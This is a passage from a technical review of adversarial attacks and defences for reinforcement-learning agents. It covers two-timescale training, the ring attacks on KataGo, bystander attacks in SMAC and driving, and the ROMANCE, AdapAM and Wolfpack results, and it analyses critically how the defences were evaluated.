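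Liu and colleagues analysed both versions. In the first, the attacker computes an exact best response and the defender takes one gradient step. In the second, both take gradient steps, but the attacker's are much larger. They prove that, for any chosen error δ and after enough steps T,

(1/T) · Σ (robust value of the policy at step t) ≥ best possible robust value − δ

The number of steps needed grows with 1/δ² in the first version and with some higher power of 1/δ in the second. The second version also uses learning rates proportional to δ⁸ for the defender and δ⁴ for the attacker. For δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the attacker's rate is 10,000 times the defender's.

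The guarantee is global, meaning that training cannot get permanently stuck at a policy that is best only among similar policies. This is unusual for adversarial training, and it depends on strong assumptions. Each policy must be a table listing the probability of every action in every state, whereas practical agents use neural networks. The starting states must adequately cover the states that matter later, which Liu and colleagues formalize by requiring a finite mismatch coefficient. The basic theorem also assumes exact gradients and applies to the average policy over training, not the last one, though they say known techniques can extend it to inexact gradients and to the last policy. The attacker's budget and the hijacked agent's usual policy are fixed throughout, so the theorem does not cover an attacker with a larger budget.

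The first test of the method used Kuhn poker, a poker game small enough for a computer to search every line of play and calculate the true worst case. Training with exact best responses converged fastest and gave the least exploitable policies. Two-timescale training came close when the attacker's learning rate was sufficiently higher than the defender's, and training with equal learning rates did worse.

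RoboSumo is too complex for an exact calculation, so Liu and colleagues froze each trained defender and trained a new attacker against it, with budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The attackers scored lowest against defenders from two-timescale training. Defenders trained at equal speeds, by self-play, or by fictitious play (which trains against a mixture of the opponent's past policies) did worse. Liu and colleagues also report that robustness still improved greatly when the test budget differed from the training budget. The attackers were adaptive, but a stronger search for attackers could still change the ranking of the defenders.

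Some later tests of cooperative teams use this method as a baseline under the name Gen-Maxmin.

### Go programs and the ring attack

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed the cycle of defence and attack much further. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when they ran their experiments, combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. It plays better with more search, which is measured in visits. One version they attacked was already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

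In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateur players could easily beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, which Go players call a cyclic group, around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounds and captures the ring. A human can defend by capturing the small group in time, but KataGo does not detect the danger.

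The threat model gives the attacker no access to the network's weights or gradients but lets it query the network on any position. The attacker uses these queries to predict KataGo's replies during its own search, which makes it stronger than an attacker that can only watch games.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. KataGo's developer had introduced the first in December 2022, when he began starting some of the program's practice games from hand-written positions containing rings. These games were 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second, Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo against an attacker, retrained the attacker, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.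 This was meant to test whether the local processing had caused the weakness.

The table compares attackers that existed before each defence with attackers trained against it. The number of visits measures how much the defender searches per move. Compute is the total used to train the new attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the total used to train the defender.

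| Defender | Older attacker's wins | New attacker's wins | New attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) | 9% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) | 467% |

All of the new attackers in the table still won by capturing rings. The defenders had learned to handle the particular rings they saw in training, but not the general threat. A person who can beat one version of the attack can almost certainly beat them all.

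### One patch after another

The first two rows of the table show the same program a few months apart. Besides the new ring attacker, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the December 2023 version. This one won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Its total training took 6% of the defender's compute.

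In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attackers to the program's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker, from 2023, against the May version of KataGo. It learned to build larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This extra training took 293 V100 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo.

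A patch therefore worked very well against the attack it was built for but did little to prevent the next one. Patching still had some benefit. No new attacker matched the 97% win rate that Wang and colleagues had achieved against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the patches narrowed the range of attacks that work.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

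The second defence tried to anticipate attacks by repeating the cycle before deployment. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. It soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker, and the final defender also beat all the earlier attackers.

It still lost to the next attacker in the series in 59% of games at 4,096 visits per move, and in 42% at 65,536. Retraining also made it a weaker player. The original KataGo network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits per move.

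Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defender. The compute needed to find attacks limits how many different ones a defender can practise against, and Tseng and colleagues propose looking for more efficient ways to find varied ones.

Stopping after some of the rounds could also have made the defence look more robust than it was. The attackers trained in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own defenders, but the ninth attacker later beat all of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably become stuck refining a mediocre strategy, so their failure was due more to the search than to the strength of the defence.

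The same problem affected the final defender. Besides the ninth attacker, Tseng and colleagues trained two others that had never faced the intermediate defenders. These two won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, using 5% and 9% of the defender's compute. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, and further training stopped helping, while the ninth attacker won 59%. A tester with only those two attackers would have concluded that the defender was nearly safe at that level of search.

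None of the three attackers had trained against opponents using more than 512 visits, but only the ninth succeeded well above that number. Tseng and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. The ninth had more training and had started from an attacker that already worked at high visits, but one of the two weaker attackers had the same starting point. They also warn that progress can be sudden. The original 2023 attack improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it found its winning strategy. A flat training curve is therefore poor evidence that no attack remains.

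One proposed way to compare defenders is to measure the least compute needed to train an attacker that reaches a chosen win rate. Testers can only put an upper limit on this number, because an undiscovered attack might need less compute.

### Changing the network

The vision transformer reached the level of top human players when it used 32,768 search visits per move. The original ring attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

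The attacker's training compute was 467% of the transformer's because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, far less than KataGo, and most of the attacker's 2,632 GPU-days had gone into the original attack. Adapting that attack to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, roughly 73% of the transformer's own training. The result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness, but it isn't evidence that attacking a transformer takes as little compute as attacking KataGo.

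Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, since a program that only meets opponents like itself may rarely encounter rings and never learn to judge them. They did not test this directly. They also describe *ResTNet*, a concurrent 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues on a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The network handled a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, though it still made mistakes. Those positions came from the old attack, so the test doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

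### Neutral bystanders in StarCraft and traffic

A more recent attack applies the same idea to cooperative teams. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added agents that belonged to neither side. In SMAC these were units that could not directly harm the team, and in a driving simulator they were other cars on the road. The attacker controlled only these agents, and the team's policies stayed fixed.

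Peng and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know the team's reward, so they rewarded the bystanders for signs that the team was failing, such as damage to its members or delays in its task. Because a bystander sees only part of the scene, a second network learned from the outcomes of whole episodes to estimate how much each step had contributed to them.

In the SMAC battle with eight marines on each side, the attack reduced the team's win rate from 95% to 8%. On MMM, a map with mixed unit types, the win rate fell from 96% to 0%. The success rate fell from 100% to 12% for three victim cars on a simulated highway, and from 72% to 28% for a single car at an intersection.

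Peng and colleagues then retrained a SMAC team once against three fixed bystanders. They give the map as MMM in the text but name a different one in the caption of the results table. The team's win rate under attack rose from zero to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. They reasonably count this as a failed defence.

The result doesn't show that retraining can't work. The team won more often with the attackers present than without them, which suggests that it had overfitted to their presence, much like the runner that practised only against the adversary. Peng and colleagues report that the retraining did not converge, and they don't describe trying a mix of attacked and ordinary games, an approach that had helped the runner. They also don't report training new attackers against the retrained team, so its 80% score is against a known opponent.

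Peng and colleagues did retrain the attackers against another defence, PATROL, which Guo and colleagues had designed for two-player contests. On a map with one marine on each side, the defended agent won 82% of games against the first attack. Peng and colleagues then changed the number of bystanders and retrained them, and the agent won 38%. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

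For driving, they tested CAMP, a defence against noisy or altered observations, instead of retraining. Under attack, the car at the intersection succeeded 44% of the time with CAMP and 28% without it. Its success rate without an attack was 82%. In the one-marine battle, the agent with CAMP won only 6% of games under attack. A defence against false readings offers little protection here because the bystanders change what really happens in the environment.

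### What carries over to cooperative teams

Almost the same testing method works for a team with fixed policies, since the team is also a frozen defender. The Go results suggest training attackers from several starting points, including attackers that beat earlier versions of the team, because the starting point can greatly change how robust the same defence appears.

Teams also need ordinary practice, perhaps more than single agents do. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they saw no fundamental conflict in Go between playing well in general and resisting attack, since the opponent is always trying to win. Their hardened program still lost some general strength. But members of a team depend on each other, and if they learn to distrust a teammate that might be compromised, they may coordinate less well with one that is behaving normally.

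Amateur Go players can defeat the ring attack, and the blindfolded runner could beat the robot on the ground, so a better response clearly existed in both cases. It is harder to tell whether a team's failure was avoidable, because a team that has lost a member's help may have no better response, as in the foraging task that needs every agent.

A Go program can also search longer before a difficult move. This reduced the success of every attack on KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested, though the best attacks still won often. Teams in SMAC usually choose actions directly from their networks, so they can't search longer. Unlike a Go program, a team may also be unable to tell which member is compromised, or whether any is.

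Two-timescale training can be applied to a team, and the framework of Liu and colleagues explicitly allows for a hijacked partner. Their guarantee is harder to extend to teams because it covers a single defender whose policy depends on the full state, while team members act separately on private histories. Even in theory, a team trained this way might therefore converge to a policy far from the most robust one.

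## ROMANCE: training against an evolving population of attackers

Gleave and colleagues thought a defender might block more kinds of attack if it trained against many different adversaries. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to cooperative teams in SMAC. Its method, ROMANCE, keeps a changing collection of attackers that differ in which agents they attack and when, and trains the team against a few of them at a time.

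### An attacker with K forced actions

The attacker sees the full state of the game, the actions the team has just chosen and the number of attacks it has left. It can override an agent's action, but over a whole episode it can do so at most K times:

Σ over all steps and agents of [forced action ≠ chosen action] ≤ K

The bracket is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they match. Yuan and colleagues set K between 4 and 8, depending on the map. They included the limit because an unlimited attacker could destroy the team completely.

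At each step, the attacker uses a trained network to choose which agent to strike, or to wait. If it strikes, a fixed rule forces the agent to take the action that the agent's own QMIX network scores lowest. On the map 2s3z, where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, the attacker can strike any one of five units or wait, so it has six options per step.

Because the team stays frozen while the attacker learns, Yuan and colleagues can prove that a strongest attacker exists among those that use this lowest-score rule. An attacker that could also choose the forced action might do more damage. A score roughly estimates how well the battle will go if the agent takes one action and then returns to its usual policy, so the rule picks the action that looks worst as a single mistake. It can miss a plan in which several mild mistakes, such as a few steps in the wrong direction, together do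 more damage.

### Choosing the moment

An attacker with eight attacks can easily waste them in the first eight steps. To discourage this, ROMANCE penalizes the attacker for straying from a reference habit of waiting 95% of the time and splitting the other 5% evenly among the agents. The attacker then picks each option c with probability

P(c) = p(c) · exp(Q(c) / λ) / Z

where p(c) is the option's probability under the reference habit, Q(c) is the damage the attacker expects from it in the long run, λ is a constant that Yuan and colleagues set to 0.04, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

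With five agents, p is 0.01 for each agent and 0.95 for waiting. The attacker is more likely to strike a particular agent than to wait only when the Q for striking exceeds the Q for waiting by at least 0.04 · ln(0.95/0.01), or about 0.18. Small opportunities therefore rarely trigger an attack. In a comparison on all six maps, attackers trained with this penalty did more damage than attackers trained without it. On the two maps where Yuan and colleagues plotted the timing of attacks, the penalty spread them more widely over the battle.

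### Making the attackers differ

Several attackers trained for damage alone may all learn the same trick. ROMANCE therefore also rewards them for disagreeing, which it measures by Jensen-Shannon divergence. For n attackers with choice probabilities v₁ to vₙ in a given situation, and average probabilities v̄, this is

JSD = (1/n) · Σ over j of KL(vⱼ, v̄)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. For two attackers, the JSD is 0 if both are certain to strike the same unit and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they are certain to strike different units. For four attackers, each certain to strike a different unit, it is ln 4 (about 1.39). ROMANCE averages the JSD over the situations in which at least one attacker strikes.

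This measure covers only which unit an attacker strikes and when. All the attackers share the lowest-score rule, so any two that strike the same unit at the same moment force the same action. The team therefore never trains against an attacker that uses a different rule to choose harmful actions, however diverse the population becomes by this measure.

### The archive and the training cycle

ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers, with up to 15 in the standard settings for 2s3z. Each round of training, called a generation, starts by drawing four attackers from the archive, favoring those that do the most damage. These four first train against a frozen team. Then the attackers are frozen, and the team trains against each of them in turn using QMIX.

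At the end of each generation, ROMANCE compares each updated attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, ROMANCE adds the updated attacker to the archive. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, ROMANCE removes the oldest attacker. Training lasts 800 generations.

In the two-entrance example, an archive would keep the left attacker available while the team learned to guard the right. Choosing attackers by damage also gives more weight to the attacks the team handles badly, which the team needs to find the hedge. However, the archive does not keep attackers for long. If all four updated attackers differed enough to join each generation, they would replace the whole archive in four generations, so how long an old attack survives depends heavily on the threshold.

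Yuan and colleagues also prove that the team can treat a fixed, deterministic attacker as part of its environment, so QMIX needs no changes. For attackers that act at random, they claim that training in a modified environment improves a lower bound on the team's value. Their proof assumes that the average of a product is never less than the product of the averages, which is false in general. For example, if X is a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1, then X · (1 − X) is always 0, but the average of X times the average of 1 − X is ¼. The error doesn't matter in practice, because averaging over a random attacker's choices makes that attacker part of the environment too. But neither result covers attackers the team has not trained against.

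### RARL, RAP and the main results

ROMANCE builds on two earlier methods. RARL (Pinto et al., 2017) trains an agent and one attacker in alternation. RAP (Vinitsky et al., 2020) replaces the single attacker with a population and samples from it uniformly. Both were designed for single agents, so Yuan and colleagues wrote team versions that use QMIX and the same lowest-score rule as ROMANCE. Comparing RARL with RAP therefore shows the effect of having several attackers, and comparing RAP with ROMANCE shows the combined effect of the diversity reward and the archive.

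The test attackers came from extra runs of ROMANCE's own generator, EGA (evolutionary generation of attackers). The table shows the percentage of battles won against them, averaged over five training runs.

| Map | K | QMIX, undefended | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 8 | 26.7 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 3m | 4 | 20.7 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 30.9 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 90.5 |
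| 8m | 5 | 42.7 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| MMM | 8 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 84.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 6 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 66.5 |

ROMANCE had the best average on every map. Its lead over RAP ranged from under 2 points on 8m to 25 on 3s_vs_3z, and was statistically significant on four of the six maps. RARL did no better than an undefended team on 1c3s5z, a map with three types of unit. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a team with many unit types overfits easily to a single attacker. Without an attack, ROMANCE teams won 94% to 98% of battles, about as many as undefended teams.

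Recordings from MMM suggest that the ROMANCE team learned to adjust when the attacker disrupted a teammate. When the attacker pulled a Marauder out of position early in the battle, the undefended team continued its assault and took heavy losses, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for the Marauder to rejoin it. Later, when the attacker stopped the ROMANCE team's medical unit from healing, healthy Marines moved forward to shield a dying one until it could be healed.

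ROMANCE's win rate on 2s3z depended heavily on the number of attackers per generation. With two, it won 66.2% of battles, hardly more than RAP, and with three it won 68.8%. With four it won 81.6%, and five or six brought no further gain. Results with two or three attackers also varied widely between runs. The effect of archive size was less clear. The average win rate rose from 71.2% with 11 places to 83.6% with 17, then fell to 78.8% with 19.

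### More attacks than the team trained for

Yuan and colleagues also tested the 2s3z teams, all trained with an attack budget of K = 8, against smaller and larger budgets. The columns show how many forced actions the test allowed.

| Team | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, undefended | 59.2 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| RARL | 72.7 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.6 |
| RAP | 81.7 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
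| ROMANCE | 89.9 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 41.5 |

ROMANCE's win rate declined steadily, even once the budget passed 8. Its lead over RAP grew from 8 points at K = 6 to 27 at K = 14. Some of its robustness therefore carried over to larger budgets, although six extra forced actions still halved its win rate. The true decline may be steeper, because Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they trained new attackers for each budget, and an attacker that learned to ration eight attacks may use fourteen badly.

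They also varied the attackers' budget K in training while keeping the test attackers the same. Training with K = 6 gave a win rate of 71.6%, ten points less than with K = 8, while K = 9 gave 84.4% and K = 10 gave 80.1%. They warn that very strong training attackers make a team too cautious, but the confidence intervals for 8, 9 and 10 overlap, so the order of those three is uncertain. These results suggest that underestimating the attacker's budget lowers the win rate more than slightly overestimating it.

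### What "unseen" meant

The EGA test attackers were new individuals, but they came from the same generator as ROMANCE's training attackers and had the same goal, the same access to the game and the same rule for forced actions. Yuan and colleagues call them unseen and say they could be regarded as outside the teams' training distribution, but they were unseen only in the weak sense that Lee and colleagues used.

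The test still shows that ROMANCE teams evidently did not just memorize the timing and targets of their particular training attackers. But it favours ROMANCE over the baselines, because only ROMANCE had trained against attackers from this generator. EGA was a good choice of generator because its attackers did more damage than a plain population or a single alternating attacker. Testing the ROMANCE team against RAP's attackers as well would have shown whether its advantage held against less familiar attackers.

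The test attackers were also transferred from other training runs, where they had developed alongside the teams in those runs. Yuan and colleagues don't report training an attacker against a finished team. Part of the attack adjusts to the team, because the rule uses scores from the compromised agent's own network to choose which actions to force. This creates a risk similar to gradient masking in image classifiers. If hardening made a network rank its worst actions inaccurately, the rule would force less harmful actions, and the team would look more robust than it was. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but testing against an attacker that learned which actions to force would have settled the question.

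The results under random attack give more reason for doubt. Yuan and colleagues tested each team against random attacks, which should be weaker than trained ones. On 3m, the ROMANCE team won 78.1% of battles under random attack and 89.7% against EGA. On 8m, it won 76.2% and 86.2%. The difference on 3m is larger than the uncertainty in the two averages. The paper doesn't make clear whether the random attacks kept to the same K. If they did, the EGA attackers were far from the worst the threat model allows, and the robust value on 3m was at most about 78%. If they didn't, the two win rates are for different threat models, and the higher one against EGA is less surprising.

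### AdapAM: misleading one agent at every step

Later tests used quite different attackers. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdapAM, which changes what agents observe rather than their actions. It attacks a frozen team without access to its networks.

AdapAM first trains a stand-in network to imitate each agent, using a second network that learns to distinguish the stand-in's actions from the agent's. The stand-in improves until the second network can no longer reliably distinguish them. Next, AdapAM trains a policy that picks one agent to mislead at each step and a harmful action for it to take. The policy's reward is the negative of the team's reward. Finally, AdapAM uses the stand-in's gradients to search for a small change to the agent's observation that would make the stand-in choose the harmful action.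 The attack works if the real agent responds to the altered observation in the same way.

The attacker has less access to the team than EGA does, since it cannot read the agents' scores. But it has more freedom in other ways, because it can interfere at every step of the battle and learns which action to induce. It is also adaptive, since it trains against the team it will face.

Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM and four earlier attacks on teams trained with plain QMIX and on teams trained with ROMANCE. The table gives win rates in percent when the attack interferes at every step. AMI directly controls one fixed agent's actions, and the 2020 attack by Lin and colleagues corrupts one fixed agent's observations.

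| Attack | 1c3s5z, QMIX | 1c3s5z, ROMANCE | 8m, QMIX | 8m, ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91 | 100 | 94 |
| AdapAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise in every agent's observations | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| AMI | 17 | 19 | 25 | 22 |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 | 29 | 32 | 37 |

ROMANCE and QMIX teams both lost every battle against AdapAM, so ROMANCE does not protect a team under this threat model. The win rates can't establish whether it helps at all, because perhaps any team would have lost every battle. Average reward can still vary when every battle is lost, but it was almost the same for both teams. On 1c3s5z it was 9.12 for ROMANCE and 9.02 for QMIX, and on 8m it was 9.80 and 9.57. An undisturbed QMIX team scored 20 on both maps.

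The other rows are more informative because the teams still won some battles. Hardening added at most 5 points against any of these attacks, and the hardened team did slightly worse under AMI on 8m. Against EGA, by contrast, ROMANCE had beaten undefended QMIX by 31 points on 1c3s5z and by 43 on 8m. Chen and colleagues trained their own ROMANCE teams and don't report the K they used or the spread between runs, so small differences in the table may be noise.

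AdapAM did more damage by corrupting observations than AMI did by fully controlling an agent's actions. This is consistent with the earlier argument that controlling an agent's actions is at least as harmful as corrupting the same agent's observations, because AMI is tied to one agent for the whole battle, while AdapAM can choose a new one at every step.

AdapAM was less effective on two maps with much larger teams, presumably because misleading one agent at a time matters less when there are more than twenty others. ROMANCE teams won 24% of battles on one map and 29% on the other, compared with 22% and 28% for undefended teams, so hardening again added almost nothing.

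### Lasting control of one unit

In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) tested ROMANCE while evaluating their own defence, BATPAL, in which agents infer which teammate is hostile. They took the trained 2s3z models that came with the original ROMANCE code and let an attacker control one unit for the whole battle. They averaged each result over the choice of compromised unit, with 50 battles per unit.

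They used seven attackers. Four came from BATPAL's own training and differ in severity, which Kazari and Dán define by the reward a reference team loses:

severity = (reward without attack − reward under attack) / (reward without attack − lowest possible reward)

Severity 1 covers attackers that cause up to a quarter of the greatest possible loss, and severity 4 covers those that cause more than three quarters. The other three attackers trained against frozen teammates. ACT's only objective is to minimize the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 also aim to behave normally enough to avoid detection, and DYN-2 puts more weight on this.

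The next table compares ROMANCE with three other teams that faced the same attackers. MAPPO is a standard algorithm for training teams, used here without a defence. Kazari and Dán trained the RAP team themselves, against attackers with lasting control. For the last column, they trained a separate team against each attacker to estimate the best possible result.

| Attacker | ROMANCE | MAPPO, undefended | RAP | Trained against this attacker |
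|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 94 | 100 |
| Severity 1 | 23 | 58 | 79 | 96 |
| Severity 2 | 8 | 11 | 39 | 94 |
| Severity 3 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 73 |
| Severity 4 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 73 |
| ACT | 5 | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| DYN-1 | 7 | 10 | 21 | 83 |
| DYN-2 | 6 | 38 | 74 | 90 |

Kazari and Dán say that the comparison is unfair to ROMANCE, which was designed for attackers that can force only a limited number of actions. They put it in an appendix and left ROMANCE out of their main results. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but the result matters to someone deciding whether to deploy a ROMANCE team, because an attacker who can control a unit for a whole battle has no reason to stop after eight actions.

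The last column shows that these battles were winnable, since a team prepared for the attack won at least 73% of them even when one of its own units was hostile. Losing one unit's help therefore can't fully explain ROMANCE's losses. The four severity attackers also beat ROMANCE without ever having trained against it.

RAP's results suggest that the threat model used in training can matter more than the variety of attackers. RAP was the weaker method in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, where both methods trained for limited attacks. Here, RAP had trained for lasting control and beat ROMANCE against all seven attackers. The comparison is confounded because this version of RAP was built on MAPPO and ROMANCE on QMIX.

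Against the mildest attackers, ROMANCE did worse than a team with no defence. It won 23% at severity 1, compared with 58% for undefended MAPPO, and 6% against DYN-2, compared with 38%. The difference between QMIX and MAPPO could explain this too, and Kazari and Dán don't report results for undefended QMIX. Another possible cause is the behaviour seen in the MMM recordings, where the team retreats until a disrupted teammate returns. This is sensible when the attacker will soon run out of attacks. But if the attacker keeps control for the whole battle, the teammate never returns, and the team gives up ground without gaining anything. Neither paper tests this explanation.

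### A wider threat model or overfitting

A ROMANCE team could fail these tests because the attackers had powers that its training never covered, in which case the designers need to train for a wider threat model. It could also fail because it had overfitted to its own attacker generator and would lose even to a new attacker limited to K actions. The designers would then need better or more varied attackers within the existing threat model.

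The later tests are strong evidence of the first problem. On 2s3z, the team's win rate fell from 81.6% against EGA to 5% against ACT, so the generalization gap is at least about 77 points when the threat model includes lasting control. A large drop was predictable because the win rate had already halved when K rose from 8 to 14.

The switch from attacking actions to attacking observations probably explains less of the failure. Hardened teams had no clear advantage over undefended ones against AMI or the attackers on 2s3z, even though both attack through actions, as ROMANCE's training attackers did. Observation attacks may add difficulties of their own.

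How much overfitting contributed is still unknown, because every later attacker differed from EGA in at least two ways. AMI, for example, attacks at every step, learns which actions to force, and stays with the same agent, and any of these could explain its success. Tests with intermediate attack budgets would help separate these causes. Chen and colleagues varied the share of steps on which AdapAM interferes, but they report those results only for undefended teams.

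A cleaner test would freeze a ROMANCE team on 2s3z, keep K at 8, and train a new attacker that chooses the forced action as well as the target and the moment. If the team's win rate fell well below 81.6%, the cause would be overfitting, since the budget and the channel would be the same as in training. Testers could then raise K gradually, training a new attacker each time, to measure the effect of the budget separately. The random attacks on 3m may already have revealed an overfitting gap of about 12 points, if they stayed within the limit of four forced actions.

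## Wolfpack: a new attack algorithm against existing defences

The later tests of ROMANCE changed several things about the attacker at once, so they couldn't show which change had beaten the team. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) changed fewer things in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their Wolfpack attack overrides agents' actions, as ROMANCE's attackers do, and differs mainly in which agents it attacks and when. It attacks one agent, predicts which teammates will help that agent, and attacks those teammates next.

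### Striking the helpers

In the experiments, each Wolfpack attack lasts four time steps. In the first step, the attack picks one agent at random and forces it to take a harmful action. In the next three, it does the same to a group of m other agents. If an episode contains K_WP attacks, each with t_WP follow-up steps, the total number of attack steps is

K = K_WP · (t_WP + 1)

Two attacks with three follow-up steps each therefore use K = 8.

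Wolfpack forces an attacked agent to take the action that gives the lowest Q_tot, QMIX's estimate of the whole team's reward, while the other agents' actions stay the same. In QMIX, raising one agent's own score never lowers Q_tot, so apart from ties, ROMANCE's attackers would force the same action on that agent.

The attack doesn't wait to see who helps. It first calculates how much the forced action lowered the team's estimate:

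ΔQ_tot = Q_tot(chosen actions) − Q_tot(actions after the strike)

It then works out how one step of learning would change each teammate's scores to make up for that loss:

Q̃ⱼ = Qⱼ − α · ∂ΔQ_tot/∂Qⱼ

Here Qⱼ is agent j's scores, and α is a learning rate. The attack converts the old and new scores into action probabilities and picks the m agents whose probabilities change most, measured by KL divergence. Suppose the update moves one agent from 50–50 between two actions to 80–20, and another from 90–10 to 91–9. The divergences are about 0.22 and 0.0006, so the attack strikes the first agent, whose behaviour seems much more likely to change.

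Lee and colleagues give an example from MMM in which the first strike pushed a unit forward into enemy fire. When they chose the four units closest to it as follow-up targets, the medical unit could still heal the exposed unit and another unit shielded it. When they used the Wolfpack rule instead, the targets were both of those helpers and two units that were shooting at the exposed unit's attackers, and the exposed unit died.

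### Choosing the moment

The attack should start when four steps of interference will cost the team most. Let D(t) be the total of ΔQ_tot over an attack that starts at step t. A transformer, a kind of network that predicts sequences, learns from past battles to forecast what will happen, which gives an estimate of D for the current step and the next 19. The attack then starts now with probability

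P(t) = exp(D(t)/T) / Σ exp(D(l)/T), summed over l = t to t + 19

Lee and colleagues set the constant T to 0.5. If all 20 steps look equally damaging, the chance of starting an attack now is 5%. If the current step has a D that is 1 higher than all the others, the chance is 28%, and if it is 2 higher, the chance is 74%. They also trained teams against attacks with other values of T. The teams were less robust when T was very low, which concentrated the attacks on a few moments, or very high, which made their timing almost random.

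### Why earlier training may not teach the response

If an attacker disrupts one agent, that agent's teammates can learn to compensate, as ROMANCE's Marines did on MMM. Lee and colleagues argue that such a team depends on these helpers staying free to act. If an agent and its helpers are rarely disrupted together, the team gets little practice at using other agents to compensate.

ROMANCE's attackers could strike an agent and then its helper, but they could strike only one agent per step, and a penalty for frequent attacks discouraged them from striking in quick succession.

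### Results for existing defences

Lee and colleagues compared seven kinds of team on the six SMAC maps that Yuan and colleagues had used, with five training runs per map. Four were trained with QMIX, RARL, RAP and ROMANCE. The fifth was trained against random forced actions, and the sixth with ERNIE, which trains agents not to change their behaviour sharply when their observations change slightly. The seventh was trained with WALL, Lee and colleagues' own defence. Each hardened team started from a QMIX team that had trained for 1 million steps, then trained for 3 million more.

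The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the six maps. The last two columns show how much of the undefended team's drop in win rate each defence prevented. For example, EGA lowered QMIX's win rate by 29.1 points. Under the same attack, ROMANCE's win rate was 17.9 points higher than QMIX's, so ROMANCE prevented 62% of the drop.

| Team | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Loss prevented, EGA | Loss prevented, Wolfpack |
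|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, undefended | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 | – | – |
| Random-attack training | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 | 25% | 41% |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 22% | 19% |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 | 29% | 22% |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 41% | 32% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 | 62% | 33% |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 82% | 91% |

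All the earlier defences still helped against Wolfpack. ROMANCE led QMIX by 19.7 points under Wolfpack, compared with 17.9 under EGA. But Wolfpack lowered QMIX's performance about twice as much as EGA did, so a similar lead made up for a much smaller share of the loss.

Of the earlier defences, training against random attacks did best under Wolfpack, although it had been one of the weaker ones under EGA. Its results varied widely with the learning algorithm. On 3m, teams trained this way won 57% of battles with QMIX. In repeats with two related algorithms, they won 89% with VDN and 17% with QPLEX.

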